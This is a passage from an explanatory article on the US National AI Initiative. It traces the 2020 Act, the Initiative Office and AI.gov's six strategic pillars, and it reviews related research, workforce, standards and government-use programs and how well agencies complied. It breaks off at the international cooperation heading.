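# The Six Strategic Pillars of the US National AI Initiative

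## The National AI Initiative, its office and the six pillars on AI.gov

The National AI Initiative is the United States federal government's coordinated program on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress created it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021. Separate agencies were already doing much of the work the Initiative coordinates, from university research grants to weather forecasting and defense. In May 2021 the White House office that supports the Initiative launched a new website, AI.gov, which grouped this work under six "strategic pillars". The first three were innovation, advancing trustworthy AI, and education and training, and the other three were infrastructure, applications and international cooperation.

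Congress did not write those headings. The sections of the Act that set up the Initiative and its office contain purposes, duties and a list of activities, but no pillars.

### The Act and its office

The Act had not advanced through Congress as a bill of its own. It became law inside the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, the trade publication MeriTalk reported, with public support from a senior Democrat and a senior Republican in the House. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* subchapter, where the text now sits, the President must run the Initiative for four purposes:

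1. to ensure that the United States keeps its lead in AI research and development;
2. to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI systems, in the public and private sectors;
3. to prepare the present and future workforce for AI across the economy and society;
4. to coordinate AI research, development and demonstration among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so that each informs the work of the others.

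Three of these are goals for the country, and the fourth, which is about how the government runs itself, is the reason the office exists.

Congress told the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science, to set up or designate the National AI Initiative Office (the Initiative Office) and appoint its head. The office's director has four legal duties. The first is to give technical and administrative support to two committees, one of federal agencies (the Interagency Committee) and one of advisers. The second is to act as the point of contact on federal AI activities for agencies, industry, universities, nonprofits, state governments and others. The third is to conduct regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights organizations. The fourth is to promote federal agencies' access to the technologies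 and expertise that come out of the Initiative, for use in their own missions.

OSTP established the office on 12 January 2021 (Federal Laboratory Consortium, *White House launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office*, 2021), eight days before Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump as president. The founding director was Lynne Parker, who was also deputy US chief technology officer (FedScoop, *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House*).

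The White House statement that day described a broader role for the office than the Act does, charging it with "overseeing and implementing" the national AI strategy. The office's four duties under the Act are support, contact, outreach and spreading know-how. Planning and budgeting belong to the Interagency Committee, a role the White House gave to the Select Committee on AI, a group of senior research officials that had existed since 2018. So when the office later drew up the six pillars, it was informing and connecting people, as Congress had asked. Its duties gave it no power to set funding or deadlines for any pillar.

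### The launch of AI.gov

OSTP released the new AI.gov on 5 May 2021, and Parker announced it on LinkedIn. The site had recent AI reports and news from the agencies, an archive of laws and executive orders, an explanation of the committees and task forces, and the six pillars. Parker had kept her post as deputy chief technology officer through the change of administration and ran the office with four policy advisers, according to FedScoop's *The federal government gets a central AI website in AI.gov*.

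The White House announcement of the launch did not mention the pillars. It restated three of the Act's four purposes and left out coordination, although it quoted Parker calling the site a view of "coordinated work across the federal government". Kei Koizumi, then OSTP's acting director, presented the site as a more accessible way to see what agencies were doing.

HealthITAnalytics' *White House Announces Website to Advance Artificial Intelligence* listed the six labels and quoted the site's passages on research and international work. Brodie's *A data science axiology* (2023) includes an appendix with the site's description of the Initiative, copied nearly two years later, on 18 March 2023. The description still listed the same six labels in the same order and said that the Initiative's work "is organized into six strategic pillars".

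The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, treated the six pillars as policy priorities, not just categories. Its *White House Launches Website for National AI Initiative, AI.gov* (2021) called trustworthy AI and international cooperation "two of six top priorities for federal AI policy". EPIC did not explicitly welcome either one, but it noted that the site embraced the AI principles of the G20 and of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

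### Two wordings for the same six

AI.gov also carried a message from the director that described the six pillars at greater length. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of the most impactful technologies*, Parker began with benefits in farming, medicine, transport and weather forecasting, then turned to worries about work, discrimination and human rights. She connected the two with the idea of "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that people design, develop and use so that it is lawful, fair, accurate, reliable, safe, secure and understandable, with regular monitoring of how it performs. She then wrote, "Six key pillars define the Nation's AI strategy", and listed them in six phrases.

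The table follows Parker's order and pairs each phrase with the label that best fits its subject, because the two lists are in different orders.

| Parker's phrase | Label on AI.gov |
|---|---|
| prioritizing AI research and development | Innovation |
| strengthening AI research infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| advancing trustworthy AI through technical standards and governance | Advancing Trustworthy AI |
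| training an AI-ready workforce | Education and Training |
| promoting international AI engagement | International Cooperation |
| leveraging trustworthy AI for government and national security | Applications |

Most rows are easy to interpret, and the longer phrases mainly narrow the labels. "Infrastructure" could mean power lines or chip factories, but Parker's phrase limits it to what researchers need. "Innovation" could mean start-ups and patents, but the passage HealthITAnalytics quoted from the site is about federal investment in fundamental research, which matches Parker's phrase.

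"Applications" is the one label that fits poorly. The word covers any use of AI, including by farmers and hospitals, while Parker's phrase covers only the government's own uses and national security. The two are matched partly because no other label was left. ExecutiveGov's *National AI Initiative Office Launches Online Portal for Programs, Initiatives*, which drew on the message, shortened the phrase to "AI and national security integration", leaving out the rest of government.

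The two texts also describe the pillars' role differently. In Parker's message, the pillars define the nation's AI strategy, while in the passage Brodie copied, they organize the Initiative's work. The second claim is more modest and better fits a set of website headings.

### Where the six came from

In her message, Parker traced many of the policies behind the National AI Initiative to *Executive Order 13859* (White House, 2019), which Trump signed on 11 February 2019. That order started the American AI Initiative, an earlier program with a similar name.

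Officials later spoke of the order's five "lines of effort". The phrase is not in the order, which has five principles and six strategic objectives. The objectives are to sustain investment in AI research, to open federal data, models and computing to researchers, to reduce barriers to the use of AI, to shape technical standards, to train researchers and users, and to carry out an action plan protecting the American advantage in AI from rivals and adversaries. These six objectives don't match the six pillars. None of them is about the government's own adoption of AI, and the last is about protecting technology. Cooperation abroad appears only in the principles and in passing in other objectives.

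The count of five comes from *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary the White House published the same day. It lists "five key areas of emphasis": research, resources, governance standards, workforce, and a joint heading for international engagement and protecting the American advantage. The summary combines regulatory guidance and technical standards into one item. By January 2021 the White House was calling the five areas "key lines of effort" and saying that the Act had written them into law.

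A year after the order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), subtitled *Year One Annual Report*, added a sixth heading, on AI in government. It came out on 26 February 2020, according to AIhub's *USA releases American AI initiative annual report* (2020). Michael Kratsios, then US chief technology officer, and Parker signed its opening letter. The report has six chapters on what it calls the "six main elements of the strategy".

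| White House summary, February 2019 | Year One report, February 2020 | Nearest pillar, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in AI Research and Development | Invest in AI research and development | Innovation |
| Unleashing AI Resources | Unleash AI resources | Infrastructure |
| Setting AI Governance Standards | Remove barriers to AI innovation | Advancing Trustworthy AI |
| Building the AI Workforce | Train an AI-ready workforce | Education and Training |
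| International Engagement and Protecting our AI Advantage | Promote an international environment supportive of American AI innovation | International Cooperation |
| (no heading) | Embrace trustworthy AI for government services and missions | Applications |

Parker's six phrases follow the same order as the six chapters of the Year One report. Both texts use the expression "AI-ready workforce", and OSTP's introduction also refers to "leveraging AI for government services and missions", which is very close to her sixth phrase. The same official was involved in both texts, so her list is probably a revision of the 2020 one.

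The short labels look more like headings written to organize a website. Edwards (2019) reported for the trade site GovConWire that the first AI.gov opened on 19 March 2019 and that Kratsios called it a "real hub" for agency projects. EPIC objected in *White House Launches AI Website, Questions About Public Input Remain* (2019) that the site, titled "Artificial Intelligence for the American People", gave the public no way to comment.

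The White House had earlier arranged AI.gov under four themes: innovation, industry, the American worker and American values. The worker theme covered apprenticeships, schooling in science and computing, and fellowships for researchers, so it leads directly to the "Education and Training" pillar. Digital Watch's *US government launches AI-dedicated website* lists two concerns under the values theme: making AI understandable, trustworthy, robust and safe, and keeping American leadership internationally. These two concerns later went into separate pillars.

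"Innovation" is the only one of the four whose name survived, but it now covers less. The old White House page on innovation included research funding, the supercomputers at national laboratories, federal datasets, and the standards work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the 2021 scheme, computing and data fit under infrastructure, and standards fit under trustworthy AI.

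### What changed with the administration

The new AI.gov site reused whole sentences from the old one. The passage on "decades-long leadership" in research that HealthITAnalytics quoted in 2021 is the opening of the Trump-era innovation page with a few words changed. For example, "American R&D investments in AI" became "AI R&D investments in the United States". Parker's closing lines, which call AI.gov a "portal" for people who want to take advantage of AI, also repeat the old introduction, but she added a clause about learning how the government advances trustworthy AI.

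The third heading changed the most. In the Year One report, OSTP had put guidance on governing AI and the development of technical standards under the removal of barriers to innovation. Parker kept both but gave them a different aim, trustworthy AI. Part of this change predated the Biden administration. The February 2019 summary had already paired governance standards with public trust, and the White House list of January 2021, from Trump's last days in office, had "setting AI technical standards" in this place. But the removal of barriers, a separate objective in the 2019 order, no longer had a heading.

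The international heading softened too. The order's fifth principle called for a favorable environment for American research, open foreign markets and protection of American technology from competitors. The terms "cooperation" and "engagement" refer to neither markets nor protection. The site's text, as quoted by HealthITAnalytics, stressed evidence-based partnerships that include diverse perspectives. It also kept part of the earlier values theme, listing freedom, human rights, privacy and the rule of law as values that American AI must reflect.

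The government's own use of AI was not new in 2021, but its place in the strategy had been uncertain. It was the sixth element of the Year One report but was not among the five lines of effort that the White House said were now law. When officials updated the old AI.gov in January 2021, the White House overview gave it a section separate from those five. That section covered a 2019 summit, a center of expertise at the General Services Administration (which handles buildings, purchasing and technology for other agencies), the AI in Government Act of 2020, and a December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies. Parker's list put government use back alongside the other five and added national security to its wording.

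That history may explain why the label "Applications" fits its longer phrase so poorly. The pillar seems to combine two different subjects. The phrase comes from the Year One report's chapter on government. The label more likely comes from the old site's industry theme, where the White House described uses of AI in transportation, healthcare, manufacturing, financial services, agriculture, weather forecasting and defense.

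## Innovation, infrastructure, and education and training

Three of the six pillars cover new research, the computers and data that researchers need, and trained people. They overlap partly because the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much university research, runs large programs under all three. AI.gov's wording doesn't always show which pillar a program belongs to, so the placement is often inferred from the program's subject. HealthITAnalytics quoted the site's passage on innovation, but for infrastructure and for education the closest thing to a definition is a phrase in Parker's message.

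### Innovation

On AI.gov, "innovation" meant federally funded research. According to the passage HealthITAnalytics quoted from the site, American leadership is due to "visionary, competitive, and high-payoff fundamental research programs", and the quality and impact of results matter as well as the amount of funding.

When the Initiative Office reused this passage from the Trump-era White House page, it changed "American" investments to investments "in the United States" and cut "our" before "financial investment". Read strictly, "in the United States" includes a foreign company's laboratory in Texas and excludes American money spent abroad, but nothing suggests that the office meant this. The edits made the text sound less like a government talking about its own achievements. Both versions describe the same policy, long-term funding of basic research, and neither gives a way to measure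 quality or impact.

Federal agencies first reported their spending on nondefense AI research under a common plan in September 2019, and in February 2020 Trump promised to double it over two years. The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) distinguishes "core AI", which is money for projects mainly about AI, from the "AI crosscut", which is money for projects mainly about something else that include AI research. Totals can differ a good deal depending on whether they include the crosscut. The council reports "unprecedented growth" from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, but only core spending can be compared over the whole period because the council has no crosscut figure for 2018. Neither figure includes classified work.

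Of the 21 federal bodies in the council's table, 18 reported work on fundamental and responsible AI research, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the patent office. Some of this work is hard to tell from ordinary agency business. For example, the Census Bureau's entry describes software that compares satellite images to find new or vanished housing, which would fit just as well under applications. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, lists more than 220 AI research programs and marks each as either "core AI" or research inspired by a use, such as cybersecurity.

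The clearest example of this pillar is the National AI Research Institutes, which are groups of university researchers working on a shared theme. In August 2020, NSF and other agencies announced the first seven, with $140 million in funding over five years, an average of $20 million each. By 2024, the government was inviting proposals for institutes on astronomy, materials and making AI more robust, according to *Research and Teach AI*, a Biden-era White House page on AI.gov.

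The program continued after the change of administration in 2025. When the White House published its AI Action Plan that July, NSF's acting head promised new institutes within weeks. NSF then announced $100 million for five new and continuing institutes and a hub to coordinate them. The institutes' subjects include materials discovery, human-AI collaboration and science education. Since the hub takes part of the money, the average award was no larger than in 2020.

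NSF also started projects with a different design. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January 2026 hearing, describes two of them:

- The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group, is to build open AI models for scientists, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from the chipmaker NVIDIA.
- A network of "programmable cloud laboratories", which researchers can run from a distance with the help of AI, is to receive up to $100 million.

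Both are research projects whose main product is a tool for other researchers, so they could equally belong to infrastructure.

### Infrastructure

In Parker's wording, this pillar is limited to research infrastructure, which covers computing, data and testbeds (controlled settings where researchers can try out a system). It does not cover commercial data centers and power supply, which are what "infrastructure" means in the AI Action Plan.

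Most of the computing came from machines that agencies were building for science in general. In June 2018 the Energy Department introduced the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and in May 2019 it announced a successor, Frontier. NSF funded Frontera, its largest machine, on a university campus, and NASA was adding processors for machine learning to its Pleiades system. By January 2026, according to the House Science Committee, the Energy Department operated three of the world's fastest supercomputers: Frontier, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. AI researchers share these machines with physicists, climate scientists and weapons laboratories, so their cost is a poor measure of what the government spends on AI infrastructure.

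The Trump administration relied on general policy for data. A March 2018 management goal led to a Federal Data Strategy for how agencies share and manage their data, and the 2019 executive order on AI required agencies to open more of it to AI researchers.

The Initiative Office contributed a directory of resources. According to Rocking Robots, a robotics news site, the office set up an AI Researchers Portal on AI.gov with links to federal data, computing and testbeds. The portal also listed grant programs, so researchers could find resources from two pillars in one place. This grouping follows the law more closely than the pillars do, because the U.S. Code lists grants, testbeds, data and computing together as one activity, "sustained and consistent support" for research, and education as a separate activity.

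### The National AI Research Resource

The most ambitious infrastructure project is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing, data and tools meant for researchers who don't work at a rich company or university. In the Act, Congress told NSF, in consultation with OSTP, to set up a task force to study whether such a resource was feasible and how to run it, but did not create the resource itself.

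The task force began work in June 2021 with twelve technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organizations. Parker co-chaired it until August 2022. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force (2022) defined the NAIRR as "a shared research infrastructure" that would give researchers and students computing, good data, educational tools and help using them. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) presented the finished roadmap in January 2023, and the task force dissolved that April, as the law required.

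NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. These partners supplied much of what the pilot could offer. On its current page about the resource, NSF lists $30 million in support from NVIDIA, including $24 million worth of computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. The Agriculture Department offered farm census data. Some contributions were for specific subjects, such as Anthropic's offer of its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change.

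By 2026, NSF reported that the resource involved 13 other agencies, 28 outside partners, more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students. NSF calls it "a proven national research infrastructure". The figures show demand and a reach into every state, but not what the 600 projects found or whether their researchers could have obtained computing elsewhere.

The resource now has four parts, which allocate computing to research projects, handle sensitive data (under the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department), connect datasets and models, and support teaching (NAIRR Classroom). NSF has invited proposals for an Operations Center that would turn the pilot into a permanent service, and it plans to add data systems from another of its programs. The CREATE AI Act, which would formally establish the resource, passed the House Science Committee in 2024, and its sponsors reintroduced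 it in 2025. It was still a bill when the committee prepared its January 2026 briefing.

### Education and training

"Education and Training" covers two tasks with little in common: producing the few thousand specialists who can do AI research, and preparing everyone else, from schoolchildren to technicians, for work in which AI is common. The earlier AI.gov had one heading for "R&D workforce training" and separate ones for schools, apprenticeships and vocational training. Parker's phrase, "training an AI-ready workforce", could mean either task, and officials have since used it for both. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Supercharging America's AI Workforce* uses "AI-ready workforce" to introduce the training of future research leaders, whereas NSF's AI-Ready America program, which began in 2026, is for workers, businesses and communities.

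The government trains AI researchers mainly through fellowships. The White House list under Trump included NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, the Energy Department's fellowship in computational science, postdoctoral posts at NIST and several Agriculture Department programs. These programs already existed, and agencies named AI as a priority within them, so it is difficult to say how much fellowship money goes to AI. The Defense Department's graduate fellowship, for instance, pays for three years of study in any of 19 disciplines, including AI. A later pilot by the Energy Department and NSF aimed to train more than 500 new researchers by 2025.

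The programs for everyone else are larger and even less specific to AI. In 2017 Trump set a goal of at least $200 million a year in grants for computer science and other technical subjects in schools. NSF's Computer Science for All program helps high school teachers teach computing and helps teachers of younger children include it in their lessons. NSF's EducateAI initiative invites schools and colleges to develop AI courses. NSF also offered $66 million in fiscal year 2019 for educating technicians, through its Advanced Technological Education program. Retraining depended largely on employers. By February 2019 more than 200 companies had pledged over 6.5 million training opportunities in all kinds of work.

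The biggest change since then came on 23 April 2025, when Trump signed an order on AI education for young people. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the aim as building interest and expertise "from an early age". The order set up a task force on AI education and required it to plan a Presidential AI Challenge, a national competition for students and teachers. A second order that month covered skilled trades and apprenticeships in general.

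*Promises and Progress*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, reviewed the results of the two orders as of late 2025. The competition was under way, and the government had published the rules in August 2025, with entries due in January 2026 and a final in June. Student teams could propose or build an AI solution to a local problem, for prizes of up to $10,000 per team member. The apprenticeship order had produced less. It gave three departments 120 days to submit a plan for reaching one million new active apprentices, but CSET found no public sign of the plan months after the deadline. However, the Labor Department had given states and territories nearly $84 million in June 2025 to expand apprenticeships.

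CSET also noted that federal job training is spread over many programs, and that government auditors had raised concerns about overlap in 2000, 2011 and 2019. SeedAI's *AI-Ready America Workshop Report*, from a two-day meeting of about 100 experts that NSF helped fund, calls the programs needed for nationwide AI readiness "underdeveloped". NSF's new program responds to this gap. Digital Watch's *National AI readiness initiative introduced in the US* describes it as an effort by several agencies to spread AI tools and training, with the Agriculture Department's research institute among the partners.

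The Trump administration has added people who build and maintain data centers to the groups it wants to train. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* (2025) calls for a single strategy across agencies for "AI infrastructure jobs", with industry helping to define the skills required. Training for these jobs would fit the 2021 label but hardly Parker's phrase, since the workers need not know anything about AI.

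### Two programs on the boundary

Research institutes that also train students could be placed under education, but they fit better under innovation. NSF chooses institutes by research theme, and students learn there by working on the research, so the training depends on research that could continue without students. The description of the Initiative that *A data science axiology* copied from AI.gov in 2023 also lists a network of research institutes separately from education and workforce training, though it does not assign either to a pillar. The case for education is that the White House called the first seven institutes "collaborative research and education institutes", and NSF announced the 2025 awards partly as a way of preparing an AI-ready workforce.

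NAIRR is harder to place, but it fits best under infrastructure. NSF uses it to provide access to equipment, data and software, whoever the user is, and the task force calls it infrastructure in its reports. Its stated purpose is to speed up research, which also suggests innovation. One of its four parts, NAIRR Classroom, exists for teaching, and one partner pledged online programming notebooks for 20,000 students. Only that part has a good claim to belong under education and training, since using shared equipment in a class doesn't make the equipment an education program.

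By 2024 AI.gov no longer separated innovation, infrastructure, and education and training. Under *Research and Teach AI*, it listed NAIRR and the institutes together at the top, followed by resources for researchers and then for teachers. It listed graduate fellowships with the resources for researchers, separately from the school programs.

| Program | Nearest pillar | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|
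| Grants for fundamental AI research | Innovation | AI.gov's text, in the passage from HealthITAnalytics |
| National AI Research Institutes | Innovation | Inferred from their purpose; the earlier AI.gov also had them under innovation |
| Supercomputers and federal datasets | Infrastructure | Inferred from Parker's phrase; the earlier AI.gov had them under innovation |
| NAIRR | Infrastructure | Inferred from the task force's definition, in a report on AI.gov |
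| Research fellowships | Education and Training | Inferred from the label; the 2024 page listed them with research |
| School, technician and retraining programs | Education and Training | Inferred from the label and Parker's phrase |

### The dispute over NSF's budget

In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half for fiscal year 2026, to about $3.9 billion. Congress sets the actual amount, but the request alarmed researchers because NSF funds much of the work under these three pillars.

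In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) argued for more federal money but did not discuss the request itself. They argued that companies will not pay for research with no obvious product, that nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from, and that limits on federal funding could leave the United States behind China. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 41 percent in 2011 to 71 percent in 2022, which leaves fewer people to train the next generation. Taufer and colleagues also noted that neither NAIRR nor a similar Energy Department program had full legal authority or funding, and warned that chips bought in a single purchase would soon be obsolete. They have a stake in this funding, since most work at universities that compete for such grants,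 one was a chair of the NAIRR task force, and NSF supported the paper.

The administration responded that it was protecting AI. Its budget request kept NSF's funding for AI and quantum research at existing levels and cut fields it considered less important. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* describes NSF as "proud to have a critical role" in the AI Action Plan. Funding for the institutes, the NVIDIA partnership and the NAIRR Operations Center followed, which supports the claim that AI remained a priority.

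That answers the charge that the administration was abandoning AI research, but not the argument that AI breakthroughs can come from research funded under other fields. Taufer and colleagues give the example of Andrew Barto, who shared computing's highest prize for his work on reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Barto's NSF grants came from programs in robotics and cognitive science as well as AI. A budget that protects only programs labeled AI could leave similar work unfunded. Cuts to other fields could also hurt AI education, because many AI students depend on fellowships that are open to every science.

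## Trustworthy AI, applications and international cooperation

The other three pillars concern how the United States governs AI, uses it and discusses it with other countries. News coverage of the launch quoted AI.gov's text on international cooperation but not its text on trustworthy AI or applications. The closest evidence for those two is Parker's message and a talk from September 2021. Parker and Erwin Gianchandani, then an adviser at NSF, briefly described all six areas in the talk's slides, *National AI Research Resource Task Force* (2021).

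### What "trustworthy" means

The slide describes a policy for advancing trustworthy AI, which is to modernize "AI governance and technical standards" while protecting privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and other democratic values. Parker's message on AI.gov defines trustworthy AI itself, using ten adjectives and one process, but doesn't explain them individually.

The table explains each property in plain language, using the example of an imagined system that screens claims for disability benefits. It also gives the matching principle from *Executive Order 13960*, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020 to guide federal agencies' own use of AI.

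| Property | Meaning for the benefits system | Principle in the 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | The agency has legal authority to use it and respects privacy and civil rights law | Lawful and respectful of the nation's values |
| Fair | People in similar circumstances get similar treatment | None |
| Unbiased | Its mistakes don't fall more heavily on one group | None |
| Accurate | It assesses most claims correctly | Accurate, reliable and effective |
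| Reliable | It goes on doing so, including on unfamiliar claims | Accurate, reliable and effective |
| Effective | It achieves its aim, such as shorter waits | Accurate, reliable and effective |
| Safe | It doesn't wrongly cut off money that people live on | Safe, secure and resilient |
| Secure | Outsiders can't alter it or steal its data | Safe, secure and resilient |
| Resilient | It withstands faults and attacks, or recovers from them | Safe, secure and resilient |
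| Understandable | Staff and claimants can find out why it flagged a claim | Understandable |
| Monitored | Staff regularly check how it performs and what results | Regularly monitored |

Apart from "fair" and "unbiased", Parker's words follow the same sequence as the order's principles, so she probably adapted them. The two additions respond to her question earlier in the message about how to prevent "unfair discrimination or bias".

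Parker's definition leaves out four of the order's nine principles. Under those four, agencies should use AI where the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, assign human responsibilities and keep records, be open about their use of AI, and be accountable for the safeguards. Her definition therefore covers the qualities of a system but barely addresses who is responsible when it fails.

It also has no thresholds or ranking. The benefits system could be accurate overall while making most of its mistakes on claims from one small group. A more complicated model might make fewer mistakes but be harder to explain to a claimant. Officials would have to settle such conflicts themselves.

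### NIST's standards plan and risk framework

NIST is the main agency for this pillar. It produces measurement methods and guidance but doesn't regulate companies. In the 2019 order on AI leadership, Trump told the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to plan the government's part in developing AI standards. NIST published the plan that August.

Technical standards are agreed specifications, such as common terms or test methods. Private bodies write most US standards, with federal staff taking part. NIST therefore recommended coordinating the agencies' standards work, researching how to measure trustworthiness, working with companies and engaging other countries, and did not propose a federal rulebook. It also distinguished levels of involvement, from following a standards group to leading it. In a later progress report to Congress, NIST repeated the plan's call for "deeper, consistent,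 long-term engagement" in standards development.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023, is a guide for organizations that build or use AI. Congress had asked for it in the Act. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
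- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with, and how.

NIST's list of trustworthy qualities is close to Parker's, but it also includes privacy, transparency and accountability. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, found that the framework "closely mirrors" the principles of the 2020 order (CDT, 2025). CDT was commenting on the Trump administration's plans, so it had a reason to stress the framework's Trump-era roots, but the framework's qualities and the order's principles do overlap heavily. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

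The second Trump administration changed the emphasis of this work. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A month later, the White House told NIST in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

The plan also uses "bias" differently from Parker, who was worried about discrimination against people. It calls for the government to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias". Testing has moved toward security. In June 2026, the administration said it would ask leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release, according to *US says it will speed development and use of AI*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.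 Submission would also be voluntary.

### Two readings of "Applications"

"Applications" can mean AI throughout the economy or, more narrowly, AI in the government's own work. The launch gives some support to the broader reading. In the White House announcement, *The Biden Administration Launches AI.gov* (2021), OSTP listed "applications of AI" among the site's contents without limiting them to government. Parker's message also opened with uses across the economy.

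On this reading, the pillar would cover most of the programs in the White House's *AI for American Industry*, a page from the earlier AI.gov:

- **Farming:** the Agriculture Department supported work on robots that pollinate, weed and pick fruit, and on machines that sort apples by quality.
- **Health:** the Food and Drug Administration approved its first AI-powered device in 2018 and later allowed the sale of software that helps detect wrist fractures. The agency that runs Medicare offered up to $1.65 million in a contest to predict outcomes such as unplanned hospital admissions.
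- **Weather:** the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) used AI and drones in forecasting Hurricane Florence. The White House credited the forecasts with more than 200,000 evacuations four days before landfall, but did not separate AI's contribution from that of the drones' sensors.

The government's role varied by program. It funded farming research, approved health products developed by others, and used AI itself in weather forecasting.

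The narrow reading includes only the last of these roles. It is based on Parker's phrase about "government and national security" and on the 2021 slide, where Parker and Gianchandani described the aim as improving government services and national security. The White House's *Executive Order on AI*, another page from the earlier site, describes one example of this work, a pilot project at the health department that led to an effort to help other agencies use AI to review regulations.

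The Partnership for Public Service's *White House launches artificial intelligence information portal* also treated AI.gov as a guide to AI in government, from predicting events to processing paperwork. This focus fits the Partnership, a nonprofit that works to improve government and had already published six reports on the subject.

The narrow reading is better supported, because Parker used it in both May and September 2021. Under that reading, a robot on a private orchard would fall outside the pillar, and the research behind the robot would belong under innovation. Weather forecasting fits either reading, and so does financial regulation, since the old industry page included the Securities and Exchange Commission's use of machine learning to detect market misconduct.

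National security AI has its own programs and rules. The Defense Department set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to speed up military use of AI, and adopted ethical principles in February 2020. The intelligence agencies adopted their own that July. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which identifies prohibited and "high-impact" uses and requires a responsible human chain of command in military operations. In June 2026, the Miami Herald reported, the Trump administration said it would speed up the use of AI for national security and warned against unlawful surveillance.

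### The 2020 order and its inventories

In the 2020 order, Trump encouraged civilian agencies to use AI and argued that adoption would "depend significantly on public trust". The main way for the public to check on agencies was an inventory, a list of each agency's current and planned uses of AI. The White House set out a sequence of steps:

1. The council of federal chief information officers decides on a format within 60 days of the order.
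2. Each agency completes its inventory within 180 days after that, and then every year.
3. Within 60 days of completing it, the agency shares the inventory with other agencies.
4. Within 120 days of completing it, the agency publishes the inventory and approves plans to fix or retire any AI that conflicts with the order.
5. The agency tries to carry out those plans within another 180 days.

The order does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or independent regulators. It also exempts AI in national security systems, AI inside common products such as word processors, and AI research. Agencies may leave classified and sensitive uses out of their inventories.

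Congress later required the inventories in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. It also told the White House budget office (OMB) to consider the order's principles when writing guidance on government AI, according to the text of the law on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site. The General Services Administration is one agency that publishes an inventory, which it says is updated annually.

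The AI Action Plan puts more weight on adoption. In it, the White House calls on agencies to give language models and training to all employees whose work could benefit from the models.

### How well agencies carried out the orders

Stanford researchers checked compliance in late 2022 and released their results that December. The later conference version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), examines what it calls three pillars of America's AI strategy: the 2019 order on AI leadership, the 2020 order on government use, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. These pillars are legal instruments, not three of AI.gov's six headings.

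The researchers divided the three texts into 45 separate requirements and searched public sources for evidence that officials had met each one.

| Legal instrument | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| 2020 order on government use | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 58% | 16% |

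The paper's table swaps the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings, as the text makes clear. The text also gives the number of implemented requirements as 11, but the percentages imply 12.

Most of the requirements are classed as "unknown", and some agencies may have acted without publishing anything, so the study doesn't show that agencies ignored nearly three-quarters of their duties. The evidence is stronger for duties with deadlines. NIST had finished its standards plan, but officials had met none of the four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, including one for guidance to agencies on buying AI and reducing discriminatory effects.

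Lawrence and colleagues identified 220 agencies that the 2020 order's inventory requirement might cover. The chief information officers did not issue their guidance until fall 2021, with a deadline of March 2022. By November 2022, 168 of the agencies (76 percent) had neither published an inventory nor appeared in a parent agency's. Among the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, the share was 62 percent.

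Those figures are hard to interpret because the guidance didn't specify whether an agency with no AI had to publish anything. It is fairer to look only at agencies that an earlier survey had found using machine learning, and nearly half of those had no proper inventory. The housing department's inventory listed no uses, although the survey had found at least one.

The 2019 order led to a separate requirement that agencies with regulatory powers publish plans for regulating AI. The researchers counted 41 agencies that were probably subject to the requirement, and only five of them had published plans. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that gave it relevant powers.

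Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions, weak leadership and a shortage of expertise. By one estimate they cite, less than 2 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into government in 2020, while 60 percent went into industry. The Initiative Office collected published inventories on AI.gov but could not make agencies produce them.

### International cooperation

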